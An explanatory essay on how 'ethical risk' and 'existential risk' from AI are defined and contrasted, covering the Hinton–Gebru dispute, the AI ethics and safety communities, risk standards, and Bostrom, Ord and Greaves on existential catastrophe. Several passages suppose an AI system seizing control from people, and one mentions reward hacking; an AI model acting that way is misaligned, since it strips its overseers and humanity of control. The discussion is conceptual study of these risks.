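# Existential Risk and "Ethical Risk" from AI: The Distinction and What the Label Leaves Out

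## Two names for the dangers of AI

Writers usually group the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) under two names. "Ethical risk", in its common narrow sense, covers unfairness, bias, loss of privacy and lack of accountability in AI systems. "Existential risk" covers human extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research helped lay the foundations of today's AI, compared the two in a CNN interview on 2 May 2023, just after leaving Google to speak more freely. Jake Tapper asked him whether he wished he had stood behind earlier whistleblowers such as Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher whom Google had forced out. Hinton replied that theirs were "rather different concerns from mine" and that they "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines that become more intelligent than humans and take over (CNN, 2023).

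Hinton was ranking two dangers, which a retelling can easily obscure. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, reports him as holding that Gebru's concerns are simply not "existentially serious", a stronger claim than he made. Hinton repeated the comparison in Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), saying that a digital intelligence that replaces humans is the more serious threat to humanity, but that bias and discrimination are happening now and need urgent action.

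Gebru's concerns came from faults in working products. She and the researcher Joy Buolamwini had tested software that classifies faces and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, against 0.8% for white men. At Google, she and six colleagues wrote a paper on large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. They argued that such models absorb the prejudices in that text and amplify them. Google told its employees to take their names off the paper, Gebru set conditions for doing so, and she lost her job in late 2020, though Google maintains that she resigned. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that by 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against her dismissal.

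Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team whom the company also forced out, spoke to the Associated Press the day after Hinton's interview. She listed discrimination, hate language and nonconsensual pornography as harms already under way, and accused Hinton of "skipping over all of those things to worry about something farther off" (O'Brien, 2023, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*).

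### Four meanings of "risk"

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "risk". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) separates several technical meanings, and Kasirzadeh gives AI examples for four of them:

- An unwanted event that may or may not happen. Human extinction is a risk of building AI that seeks power.
- The cause of such an event. Releasing a model after too little testing is a risk.
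- The probability of the event. The risk that a chatbot answers a question wrongly is about 5%.
- The expected cost of the event, which is its probability multiplied by its severity. If a medical chatbot has a 1% chance of giving bad advice in a consultation, and the average liability claim for bad advice is $500,000, the risk is $5,000 per consultation.

Many technical disciplines now treat expected cost as the standard meaning of "risk". Risk analysts adopted this meaning after a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor safety. It has had almost no effect on ordinary speech, in which a risk is just something bad that could happen.

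Which danger counts as the greater risk can depend on what "risk" means. If it means probability, discrimination by AI systems is a far greater risk than extinction, because it is already happening. If it means expected harm, a small chance of extinction can outweigh almost anything, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. But that calculation needs a probability, and nobody has measured one for extinction by AI. Decision theorists reserve "decision under risk" for cases with known probabilities and call the other cases "uncertainty", so by their usage extinction from AI is hardly a "risk". Someone who thinks of risks as causes may see less to disagree about, since hasty testing could lead to both a biased hiring tool and a system that people cannot stop. The loose everyday sense, a possible bad outcome that people judge by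 its probability and severity, at least covers both Hinton's worry and Gebru's.

### Two research communities

Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety, said that year that he had until recently thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were near synonyms, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024) retells the story in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, but finds the remark overstated and says the fields differ mostly in emphasis.

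Both fields took formal shape from the mid-2010s, as organisations began to put AI systems to practical use, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026). AI ethics drew on critical theory, research into algorithmic bias, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies and technologies shape each other. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) dates one of the field's early groups, on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, to December 2014 and the AI Now Institute to November 2017. The field's two largest conferences followed in 2018. Its researchers mostly study systems already in use. They ask who is wrongly jailed because of a face-matching program, who fails an automated screening for a job or a loan, and who can be held responsible. Many look for remedies in law and in giving the affected people a say in design.

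The worry behind AI safety is older. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned against handing power to machines whose purposes differ from ours. The present community began to form in the early 2000s, as *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* recounts, around effective altruism (a movement for doing the most good with limited resources), longtermism (the view, loosely, that people in the far future count as much as people now) and the study of existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky did much of its early thinking about machines more intelligent than humans. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper, turned these fears into engineering problems, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and the problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check.

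The two fields can look at the same failure differently. Amazon once built a recruiting tool that favoured men, because the résumés in its training data came mostly from men. Going by the sketch in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), a safety researcher would tend to say that the designers gave the tool the wrong objective. An ethics researcher would point to the history of hiring that the tool carried forward and ask whose interests the objective served.

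The words "safety" and "ethics" do not require this division of labour. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines the simple view that AI safety is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include Gebru's study of face classification. The paper finds this view appealing, but in tension with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. The narrower associations were well established by the time *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) matched AI safety with the risk of "extinction" and research on fair machine learning with "inequity". AI safety has since widened to include governance and the safety of whole systems, partly in answer to its critics. The two communities remain socially distant, though, and more than four in five collaborations in Roytburg and Miller's data stay within one of them.

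### The extinction statement

The dispute was some years old by the time most people heard of it. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, published in December 2022, Gebru (2022) accused effective altruists of driving the AI research agenda and setting off a race to build harmful systems. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for at least six months. The letter gathered over 30,000 signatures, but other researchers who work on the harms of AI sharply criticized it because they thought it dwelt on speculative dangers and passed over the damage the industry was already doing.

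On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The more than 350 signatories included Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not Meta's leaders.

The statement's preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement was meant to overcome this. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the forum LessWrong, spoke of moving the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions that the public treats as respectable. The one-sentence statement does not mention bias, jobs or surveillance, but the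 Center for AI Safety's accompanying *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) calls it crucial to address the harms that people around the world already feel.

That assurance persuaded few critics. Brauner and Chan, who volunteered to help draft the statement and collect signatures, report in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that the objection they heard most often was that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They call the choice between the two a false dichotomy because both have the same causes, such as commercial pressure to release systems without enough checks. Häggström looked for equal hostility on both sides, but found that demands for the other camp to give up public attention came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He acknowledges that he sympathizes with AI safety. One would also expect his finding if safety researchers had the attention and ethics researchers felt the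 lack of it.

The camps have not merged since. In August 2026, Bo and colleagues still described them as dominant and divisive, although the study recruited most of its respondents through a conference that brings both camps together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes four ways researchers handle the tension. Some try to discredit the other side, some refuse to discuss the disagreement, others share conferences and committees without addressing it, and a few work jointly on problems that both fields have, such as the opacity of AI systems.

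### Three claims about what the names hide

The quarrel is partly about money and attention, but it is also about labels, and three separate claims about labels run through it.

One problem with the term "ethical risk" is that it hides extinction-scale risk. A company board that asks for a list of its AI's ethical risks will probably get one that covers bias, privacy and transparency, but the list may not cover whether people could still stop the system if it went wrong. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, observe that people often take "ethics" to mean a short list of faults in AI models. They find this odd, since protecting people in the distant future is itself an ethical question. Kasirzadeh follows the common usage, using "ethical risk" and "social risk" interchangeably for dangers that are not existential individually.

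Another complaint about the word "ethical" is that it hides social and political harm by reducing it to conduct and principles. Moderators in Kenya, some paid as little as $1.32 an hour, have reported severe trauma from viewing videos of murder and abuse so that ChatGPT could learn to recognise explicit content. A company can answer an "ethical" objection to this with a code of conduct, without changing wages or bargaining power. Safiya Noble, who wrote a book on racism in search engines, was suspicious when Google announced an Ethical AI team because its subsidiary YouTube had been slow to act against extremist content. Bristow and colleagues record a similar objection to the safety community's word "misalignment", which sounds like a euphemism when a biased decision has denied somebody a job or a loan.

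The remaining claim is that the other name, "existential risk", hides some dangers by setting up a separate category. Its usual form is the distraction argument, that attention to existential risk takes attention or resources from present harms. AlgorithmWatch, a civil-society organisation, holds a mild version. It takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the outsized attention that "superintelligence" receives while models already in use need governing. Kasirzadeh's objection is more about causes than attention. People who treat existential and social risks separately may never ask whether many smaller harms could weaken a society until some shock makes it collapse.

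All three claims could be true at once, since a word can be too narrow in more than one way, but their remedies conflict. Anyone who thinks that "ethical" obscures the risk of extinction will want to give extinction its own heading, and critics of the existential category object to that heading.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Definitions and arguments can show whether a label leaves something out by its meaning and whether there is a good reason to set extinction apart, but not how people use the label. An officer who works from a narrow definition of ethical risk may still worry about extinction.

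For effects on people, surveys and experiments are the better guide. Häggström explains why the distraction argument needs them. If AI ethics and AI safety compete for a fixed amount of attention, one can gain only at the other's expense. But if alarm about extinction makes people care more about AI in general, total attention grows, and ethics may gain too. An experiment can show which effect a warning has on readers soon after they read it. It is much weaker evidence of where a ministry or a foundation puts its money over several years.

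Counts of papers, risk lists and news stories record what researchers and journalists produced, but they depend heavily on how the sample was drawn. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compare 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers, but these similar totals don't show the relative size of the fields. The ethics papers come from two conferences, while many of the safety papers come from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers because AI safety has no dedicated peer-reviewed conference. Counts also can't show why a study was never done, which is one reason Bo and colleagues questioned researchers directly. And if stories about extinction rise while stories about bias fall, the first trend need not have caused the second.

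The wording of laws and official guidance shows how governments classify each danger and what duties they attach to it. In these documents, the duties matter more than the vocabulary, because a law could require developers to test whether people can keep control of their systems without using the word "extinction".

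## What "ethical risk" means

Organisations that manage risk usually keep a risk register, a list of the things that could go wrong, with a judgement of how serious each is and a note of who should deal with it. Suppose that the register of a company that develops AI has four entries:

- a hiring tool that is biased against some applicants
- a chatbot that encourages users to harm themselves
- a model that helps somebody design a pathogen
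- an AI system that seizes control from people

The company's ethics officer has to decide which of these are ethical risks without an agreed definition. In *Ethical risk for AI*, Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) reviewed existing definitions and found that writers use the term inconsistently. In business ethics, it mostly refers to misconduct by staff. They quote a guide for managers that calls it "the risk of consciously adopting unethical behaviour", which covers fraud and broken rules. By that definition, a manager who sells the biased hiring tool creates an ethical risk only if they know it is biased. More recent definitions, written with robots and AI in mind, are based on harm, values or responsibilities.

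### Ethical risk as the probability of harm

BS 8611 is a guide to the ethical design of robots from BSI, the British standards body. Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics, thought it was the first published standard of its kind, according to The Guardian's *Do no harm, don't discriminate* (2016). Its terms follow those of safety engineering, where a hazard is anything that could cause harm. Winfield and Winkle quote the definitions from the 2016 edition in *RoboTed* (2020). Ethical harm is whatever is likely to damage "psychological and/or societal and environmental well-being", and an ethical hazard is anything that could cause such harm. Ethical risk is the "probability of ethical harm occurring", given the "frequency and severity of exposure to a hazard". The guide lists 20 hazards and risks, including deception, addiction and loss of employment, in four groups: societal, application,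 commercial and financial, and environmental.

This is already much broader than bias and privacy. The hiring tool damages societal well-being, and the chatbot is a clear case of psychological harm.

The pathogen is harder to place, because the definition of ethical harm does not mention injury or death. BSI leaves physical safety to its safety standards, though BSI (2023) adds that physical hazards "imply ethical hazards". A trade-press guide, *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), attributes this to the fear and stress that most physical hazards can cause. Oddly, a man-made epidemic would then be an ethical risk because it would frighten people and disrupt society, while the deaths would be left to the safety standards. Those standards cover industrial, personal care, service and medical robots, not a language model that gives advice on viruses. One hazard in the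 guide's table does fit a model that mistakes a would-be poisoner for a biology student. It is a robot's inappropriate trust of a human, and the resulting risk is "malign or inadequate human control".

The guide has several headings that could cover an AI takeover. The 2016 edition warned about self-learning systems that exceed their remit and about machines that "might develop new or amended action plans" with unforeseen consequences. The hazards in the 2023 edition include "loss of human control". In *EHAZOP*, Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2024) used these hazards to assess Ari, a humanoid robot, in an imagined scenario where it offered lonely people a video call and reminded them to take their medication. Under "loss of human control", they recorded the danger that Ari's interruptions would stop a user from concentrating. The ethics officer could put an AI takeover under the same heading,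 but the heading wouldn't show how much worse a takeover would be.

Two other features of BS 8611 give strange results. Read literally, it uses severity to describe the exposure, not the harm, so an unlikely takeover would be a small ethical risk however many people it killed. Assessors do not seem to read it that way. When Winfield and Winkle assessed an imaginary robot teddy bear, they rated each hazard by its likelihood, but they also cited the gravity of the consequences when they advised against using the bear as a child minder. The 2016 edition also recommends that a robot's ethical risk be no higher than the risk of a human operator doing the same thing. A hiring tool could meet that standard by being no more prejudiced than the recruiters it replaced, but a takeover has no obvious human operator to compare it with.

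Strictly speaking, all four entries may be outside the guide's scope, because they could all be pure software and the foreword to the 2016 edition says that the guide does not address "non-embodied autonomous systems". BSI withdrew that edition on 27 March 2023, according to its catalogue entry for *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), and replaced it with BS 8611:2023. BSI lists changes to the table of hazards and to the clauses on ethical guidelines and on verification, along with editorial corrections, but does not list any changes to the definitions.

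### Ethical risk as a threat to values

In June 2021, IEEE, an international association of engineers, approved IEEE 7000, a procedure for dealing with ethical concerns during the design of systems, including AI. Douglas and colleagues quote its definition of ethical risk, "[a] risk to ethical values". In the standard, risk means the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and an ethical value is a value "in the context of human culture" that helps people judge right and wrong. IEEE (2021) lists the standard as active and shows no project to revise it. The international standards bodies adopted it in November 2022 as part of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022).

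Whether something is an ethical risk under IEEE 7000 depends on the values the project team has written down. The standard's statement of purpose, reproduced by the AI Standards Hub, gives transparency, sustainability, privacy, fairness and accountability as examples. The team consults stakeholders and considers the culture in which people will use the system. *Ethical considerations in Risk management of autonomous and intelligent systems* (Jedličková, 2024) describes the next step, in which the team estimates the likelihood and severity of damage to each value and chooses controls. The paper includes safety and security among the values.

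The hiring tool threatens fairness, which any team would probably list as a value. The chatbot and the pathogen threaten safety, and so would a takeover in which people died. But a takeover that left everybody alive and comfortable would be an ethical risk only if the team had also listed human control. IEEE 7000 has an annex on control over AI systems, but the annex is "informative", meaning it offers guidance but sets no requirements. Two companies could therefore follow the same procedure for the same model and disagree about whether losing control of it is an ethical risk.

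Reid Blackman's *Ethical Machines* (2022), a book for organisations that develop or use AI, also starts from an organisation's values. As Douglas and colleagues summarise it, Blackman does not define ethical risk explicitly but sorts it into seven categories:

- physical harm
- mental harm
- autonomy, which covers privacy violations
- trustworthiness and respect
- relationships and social cohesion
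- social justice and fairness
- unintended consequences

He advises organisations to work out which "ethical nightmares" they most need to avoid, given their industry and their relationships with stakeholders. He sees managing ethical risk as a way for an organisation to avoid breaching its own values.

Blackman's categories cover the pathogen, since physical harm is one of them. A takeover also fits, as physical harm or as an unintended consequence, but "unintended consequences" could include almost anything, so nobody would think of a takeover in particular from reading it. An officer who sees "autonomy" next to "privacy violations" will probably think of leaked data before thinking of people who cannot switch a system off, though autonomy might seem the natural category for a takeover. Relying on an organisation's own values is also a problem because, as Douglas and colleagues mention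 in a footnote, those values may differ from the values of the society around it. A company that cared little about human control, for example, would not count losing it among its nightmares.

### Harms, wrongs and responsibilities

A harm sets back somebody's interests, while a wrong is a failure to treat somebody as one ought to, for instance by ignoring their rights. People can be wronged without being left worse off. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a reckless driver who hits nobody and damages nothing, but who may still have wronged other people. People can also be harmed without being wronged, as when an applicant loses a job to a better candidate in a fair contest.

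The difference between harms and wrongs matters for the register. Suppose the company releases a model without checking whether it can help design a pathogen, and by luck nobody ever asks it to. Someone who counts only harms will find nothing to report, while someone who counts wrongs will say that the company had no right to risk other people's lives. One could avoid this disagreement by treating the violation of a right, or even mere exposure to danger, as a kind of harm. But Blackman warns that equating harms with wrongs obscures the cases in which one occurs without the other, and Douglas and colleagues add that calling exposure to risk a harm has difficulties of its own.

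An AI system might seize control and then look after people well, so that their health and incomes improved. A test based only on harm would have trouble explaining what was bad about this, but people would have an obvious complaint, because they would no longer have any say in their own future.

Douglas and colleagues define an ethical risk for AI as the possibility that a stakeholder connected to an AI system will fail in an ethical responsibility towards another stakeholder. Stakeholders are people or groups who may affect the system or be affected by it. Their responsibilities include preventing foreseeable damage and explaining afterwards why something happened. Douglas and colleagues assume that only humans are moral agents, so in their view an AI system cannot have such responsibilities.

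All four entries can meet this definition. The company owes applicants a fair assessment and owes users a chatbot that will not push them towards self-harm. The person who designs the pathogen commits the graver wrong, but the company also fails in its duty if it has taken no precautions. In the takeover, given the authors' assumption, the AI system wrongs nobody, and any failure belongs to the people who built it, released it or allowed its release.

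On the most natural reading of that last answer, if everyone involved did all that others could fairly ask of them and the system took over anyway, no ethical risk would have come about, because nobody failed in a responsibility. Yet people would have lost control for good. The definition also divides the danger before the event. If the company put the chance of a takeover at 1% and believed that half of this came from possible negligence, only that half would be ethical risk. The rest would presumably be technical risk or bad luck, although the people exposed to it would have no reason to care about the difference.

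### Who decides, who is exposed and who benefits

Douglas and colleagues use three roles that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson distinguishes in any risk to work out who owes what to whom. Someone decides to take the risk, someone is exposed to it, and someone benefits from it. A person who climbs alone for pleasure has all three roles, so nobody else has much reason to complain. When different people have these roles, those exposed to the risk may depend on a decision-maker they have no power over.

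With the hiring tool, the employer makes the decision and gains from cheaper screening, while the applicants bear the risk of unfair rejection. Economists call this a negative externality, a harm that falls on people outside the transaction, and it gives the employer a reason to be careless. The chatbot's developer decides how it behaves, while its users benefit from it but are also exposed to its faults. Douglas and colleagues call this arrangement paternalistic, although a developer that charges for its chatbot also benefits. The pathogen endangers people who have never used the model, while the model's developer and whoever misuses it make the decisions.

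A takeover would harm the developer along with everyone else, so the developer has a reason for caution that the employer lacks, but nobody else gets a say. Douglas and colleagues borrow a comparison from Maheshwari and Nyholm's discussion of self-driving taxi trials. The passengers chose to get in. Pedestrians and other drivers did not, and they cannot keep the taxis off their roads except by campaigning for a ban. Maheshwari and Nyholm call the company's relationship with these people "dominating" because the company can impose the risk at its own discretion within the limits of traffic law. People outside the AI industry are in much the same position as the pedestrians when a company builds a system that might escape control. An applicant whom a hiring tool screens without her knowledge is in that position too, so comparing the roles shows a similarity between two entries that seem to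 have little in common.

This scheme would stop working after a successful AI takeover. The AI system would be making the decisions, but Douglas and colleagues require a decision-maker to be a moral agent and assume that only humans are, so nobody would hold the role. Their account can describe the wrong that people do by risking a takeover, but it covers little of the situation that would follow.

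### The register under each definition

Some lists of ethical risks are much narrower. *Achieving a Data-driven Risk Assessment Methodology for Ethical AI* (Felländer, Rebane and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on fairness, transparency and accountability and lists eight risks for organisations: privacy intrusion, amplified discrimination, violation of autonomy, social exclusion, harm to safety, harm to information security, misinformation, and loss of access to public services. The review concentrates on unintentional harm, so it largely leaves out deliberate misuse, such as using AI to make a pathogen. It defines "harm to safety" as physical harm to "an individual or organization" from underdeveloped AI and an organisation's negligence, a definition that hardly fits an AI system advanced enough to overpower humanity.

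The table applies each definition to the register, treating BS 8611 as if it covered software. The last row gives the common narrow sense of "ethical risk".

| Definition | Biased hiring tool | Chatbot that encourages self-harm | Help in designing a pathogen | AI system that seizes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BS 8611: probability of ethical harm | Yes, societal harm | Yes, psychological harm | In part: fear and disruption count, but deaths fall under safety standards | Yes, societal harm or "loss of human control" |
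| IEEE 7000: risk to ethical values | Yes, if the team lists fairness | Yes, if the team lists safety | Yes, if the team lists safety | Only if the team lists human control, or if people would die |
| Blackman: seven categories | Yes, fairness | Yes, mental and physical harm | Yes, physical harm | Yes, but no category points to it |
| Douglas and colleagues: failure of responsibility | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as far as people would be at fault |
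| Felländer and colleagues: eight risks | Yes, discrimination | Yes, autonomy and safety | No, the harm is intentional | Hardly |
| Narrow sense: unfairness, bias, privacy loss, lack of accountability | Yes | No | No | No |

The hiring tool is the only entry that counts as an ethical risk under every sense of the term, which may be why it comes to mind as an example. The chatbot's place in the last row is more surprising, because a single user's death after a conversation with a chatbot is far from an existential catastrophe, yet the narrow sense has no obvious place for it. An organisation that uses "ethical risk" in that sense will overlook some ordinary dangers as well as the extreme ones.

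### The broad sense and the narrow sense

In its broad sense, "ethical risk" covers any risk that those who build, use or govern AI may harm or wrong people. Human extinction caused by an AI system would be such a harm, so existential risk from AI is one kind of ethical risk in this sense. Stahl (2021) takes a similarly wide view and discusses issues that arise from artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with human-like general ability, in the same chapter as the ethical issues of machine learning. Asking whether a danger is ethical or existential makes sense only if "ethical" has its narrow sense, which excludes existential risk.

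Both usages are acceptable, but switching between them without noticing causes problems. If a company checks only the narrow list and its directors understand "ethical" broadly, the directors will believe that somebody has considered loss of control when nobody has. The complaint that the word hides the danger of extinction is strongest in cases like this.

If the company used the broad sense consistently, its list would include the takeover, but only as the same kind of risk as the hiring tool. None of the definitions puts harm from which humanity could never recover in its own category, so the company would need a separate scale of severity to distinguish it.

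### Ethics as a way to judge every risk

One could also deny that "ethical" names a type of risk at all. Risk managers usually sort risks by what causes them or by what they damage, as with technical, legal, financial and safety risks. One can ask about a risk of any type whether it is acceptable to impose it on somebody. Jedličková comes close to this view when she treats ethical analysis as part of AI risk management in general. So does *How often are ethical risk assessments required?*, a training card written for the UK Ministry of Defence. It tells project teams to assess ethical risks when a project begins, when something significant changes, and during regular reviews. Teams are to consider whether the system is reliable and whether operators can intervene, as well as whether it is biased.

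It is plausible that every risk is open to ethical judgement. Winfield and Winkle's assessment of the toy bear includes batteries that might overheat, which is a physical danger, but one can still ask whether the parents knew about it and whether the manufacturer chose a worse battery to save money. Similarly, the hiring tool's bias is a technical fault and may be a legal liability, and calling it an ethical risk does not put it in a separate category. If every risk is open to ethical judgement, nobody can set extinction aside because it is a "safety" matter and not an "ethical" one.

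The drawback is that headings prompt people to look for particular kinds of risk. Because Winfield and Winkle had a heading for psychological risks, they considered whether parents might rely too much on the bear as a child minder, and they recommended removing that function. A check of the bear's batteries and moving parts would have missed the problem. Menon and colleagues worked through prompts such as "more", "less" and "opposite" and identified two hazards that BS 8611 did not list. And if "ethical" applies to every risk, it cannot be used to distinguish ethical risks from legal and technical ones, which is how Douglas and colleagues wanted to use it.

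The view that ethics is a way of judging risks seems logically right, since no risk is ethical instead of being physical or financial. An organisation could list risks under the ordinary headings and then ask of each one who decides, who is exposed, who benefits, and whether the people exposed have any say. An AI takeover would then get the same ethical scrutiny as a hiring tool, provided somebody had put it on the risk register. Jedličková's findings suggest that this can't be assumed. She brings ethics into all of risk management, but the key risks she reports concern transparency, accountability, privacy, bias and unintended consequences, which is close to the narrow list.

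## Where the line around existential risk is drawn

A company needs a scale of severity to record that an AI takeover would be worse than a biased hiring tool. The usual starting point is Nick Bostrom's scale. His *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as a threat that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Most of the difficulty is in the second condition, because people can't count lost potential the way they count deaths and have to argue about it instead.

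### Scope and severity

Bostrom sorted disasters into a six-cell grid by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). People can recover from an endurable disaster or find ways to cope with it, while a terminal one kills them or cripples them irreversibly. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Among the other cells, a stolen car is personal and endurable, a death is personal and terminal, a recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal.

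Bostrom counts a lifetime prison sentence and the permanent enslavement of a people as "terminal," along with death. "Endurable" disasters can still be severe. Although many victims of a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years could not recover, he classes it as an endurable global disaster because humanity could eventually recover from it.

Later versions of the grid added time. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) describes a 2008 version in which an existential risk has to affect all the generations that could ever exist. The fullest version, in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), extends the scope scale to "trans-generational" disasters, which affect numerous generations, and "pan-generational" ones, which affect all or almost all future generations. Its severity scale runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which means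 death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life. An existential risk is at least pan-generational and at least crushing. A global tyranny that soon collapsed would be crushing but not pan-generational, so it would not count as an existential risk.

In the 2013 grid, the possibility of recovery affects both severity and scope. It is part of the definition of "crushing" severity, and it limits scope because a disaster that humanity overcomes after three centuries falls short of affecting almost all future generations. Kasirzadeh finds that writers typically use the same two measures to separate existential risks from social ones.

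Probability is a third dimension, but it doesn't affect whether a risk counts as existential. Before the first atomic bomb test, some of the people involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still calls the test an existential risk, because people have to make decisions based on what they know at the time. Even an unlikely danger can qualify. Bostrom's 2002 list of ways humanity might suddenly go extinct includes the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody shuts it down. The word "existential" describes how bad a danger would be, so deciding how much to worry about it also requires estimating how likely it is.

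### Ord's single decisive event

The moral philosopher Toby Ord gave a shorter definition in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, quotes it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and considers it essentially equivalent to Bostrom's, since extinction destroys potential too. Strictly, Ord's wording defines an existential catastrophe, and an existential risk is the risk of one.

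Ord also set a condition that Bostrom's definition lacks, which is that a catastrophe is "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events" that add up to something bad. In the passage, which Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord says a true existential catastrophe would be the decisive moment of human history, "the point where we failed". Kasirzadeh treats the passage as an example of the conventional view that existential catastrophes from AI would be sudden.

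But an event can be decisive without being sudden. Ord himself dates a slow disaster, such as extreme climate change, by its point of no return, which could come long before the worst of the damage. The decisive event can also go unnoticed. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that takes over the world and can never be overthrown because its AI is so powerful. Only the inner circle knows this, and everyone else keeps hoping for liberation. If people later discovered the truth, it would be terrible news, but intuitively the catastrophe happened at the takeover.

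Ord's condition excludes many routes to a permanent loss if it requires the event to be abrupt. But if it requires only a point after which recovery is no longer realistic, it excludes very little, because almost any permanent loss has such a point, even if historians could not date it.

### Catastrophes that humanity survives

Catastrophic risk ranks below existential risk in severity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population over a wide area but humanity can eventually recover. Its historical examples include the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people. A risk is existential if humanity could never recover its full potential, whether because everyone had died, AI systems had permanently disempowered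 people, or a totalitarian regime had become impossible to remove.

Ten per cent of the world's population is about 800 million people. They need only be affected, not killed, so mass unemployment could qualify. The figure seems to be a rule of thumb, because some of Grey and Segerie's examples fall short of it. For example, a cyberattack that crippled one nation's financial system would affect 10% of humanity only if that nation were India or China.

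Other writers set different thresholds, as do laws. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives "several million fatalities" or severe disruption of the global social and political order as examples of catastrophic harm. Five million deaths would be about 0.06% of the world's population. Chin also counts existential risks as a subset of catastrophic risks, whereas Grey and Segerie treat the two as successive bands on a scale. Two reports on "catastrophic risk" could therefore cover very different harms.

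Death tolls help to distinguish catastrophes from smaller disasters, but no death toll short of extinction is enough to make a catastrophe existential. That depends on the prospect of recovery. A pandemic that killed 99% of humanity would leave around 80 million people, and if their descendants rebuilt civilisation, it would not have been an existential catastrophe. A regime that took power without bloodshed might be one if it could never be removed.

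### Which parts are factual

How many people would die, how far the damage would spread and whether humanity could recover are questions of fact, so evidence could in principle settle disagreements about them. But they are hard to answer. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, point out that arguments about such events have to be theoretical because the events have no precedent. Recovery is especially hard to judge, since even people living under a global dictatorship could not be certain that it was permanent.

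Potential is different. Bostrom's 2013 paper divides existential risks into four classes, using the idea of "technological maturity", the point at which humanity has nearly as much productive power and control over nature as it could ever feasibly get:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets there, for instance because civilisation collapses for good or a stable world regime blocks new technology.
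- Flawed realisation: humanity gets there, but in a way that is dismal and beyond repair.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity gets there with good prospects and later ruins them permanently.

Bostrom says that the first two classes are purely descriptive and that the other two depend on values. But calling stagnation a catastrophe requires a moral view, even if checking whether a civilisation has stagnated does not. By his definition, people who lived peacefully for a million years with roughly today's technology would have suffered an existential catastrophe, because a mature civilisation could support astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives. This reasoning will persuade people who think that more good lives make a world better, but many others won't see why the million years were a disaster.

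Bostrom also suggests that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks such a transformation would destroy what is valuable in human life would welcome the ban. They could agree with Bostrom about all of the ban's consequences and still not consider it an existential catastrophe.

Greaves considers two possible definitions of "potential" and finds that both fail. The first is the value of the best future that is still possible. By this definition, no potential would be lost under a global dictatorship that had a 99% chance of lasting until humanity died out and a 1% chance of being overthrown, because the best future would still be possible. The second is how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could. This fails because a permanent dictatorship is a catastrophe precisely because people will not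 act as well as they could.

Greaves concludes that potential should mean expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. In a slightly simplified form of her definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if

E(before) − E(after) > α × [E(before) − E(extinction)]

where E is the expected value of the future and α is some large fraction. "Extinction" here means that humanity dies out at once and painlessly. An event therefore counts if it destroys a large part of what immediate extinction would destroy. Greaves suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

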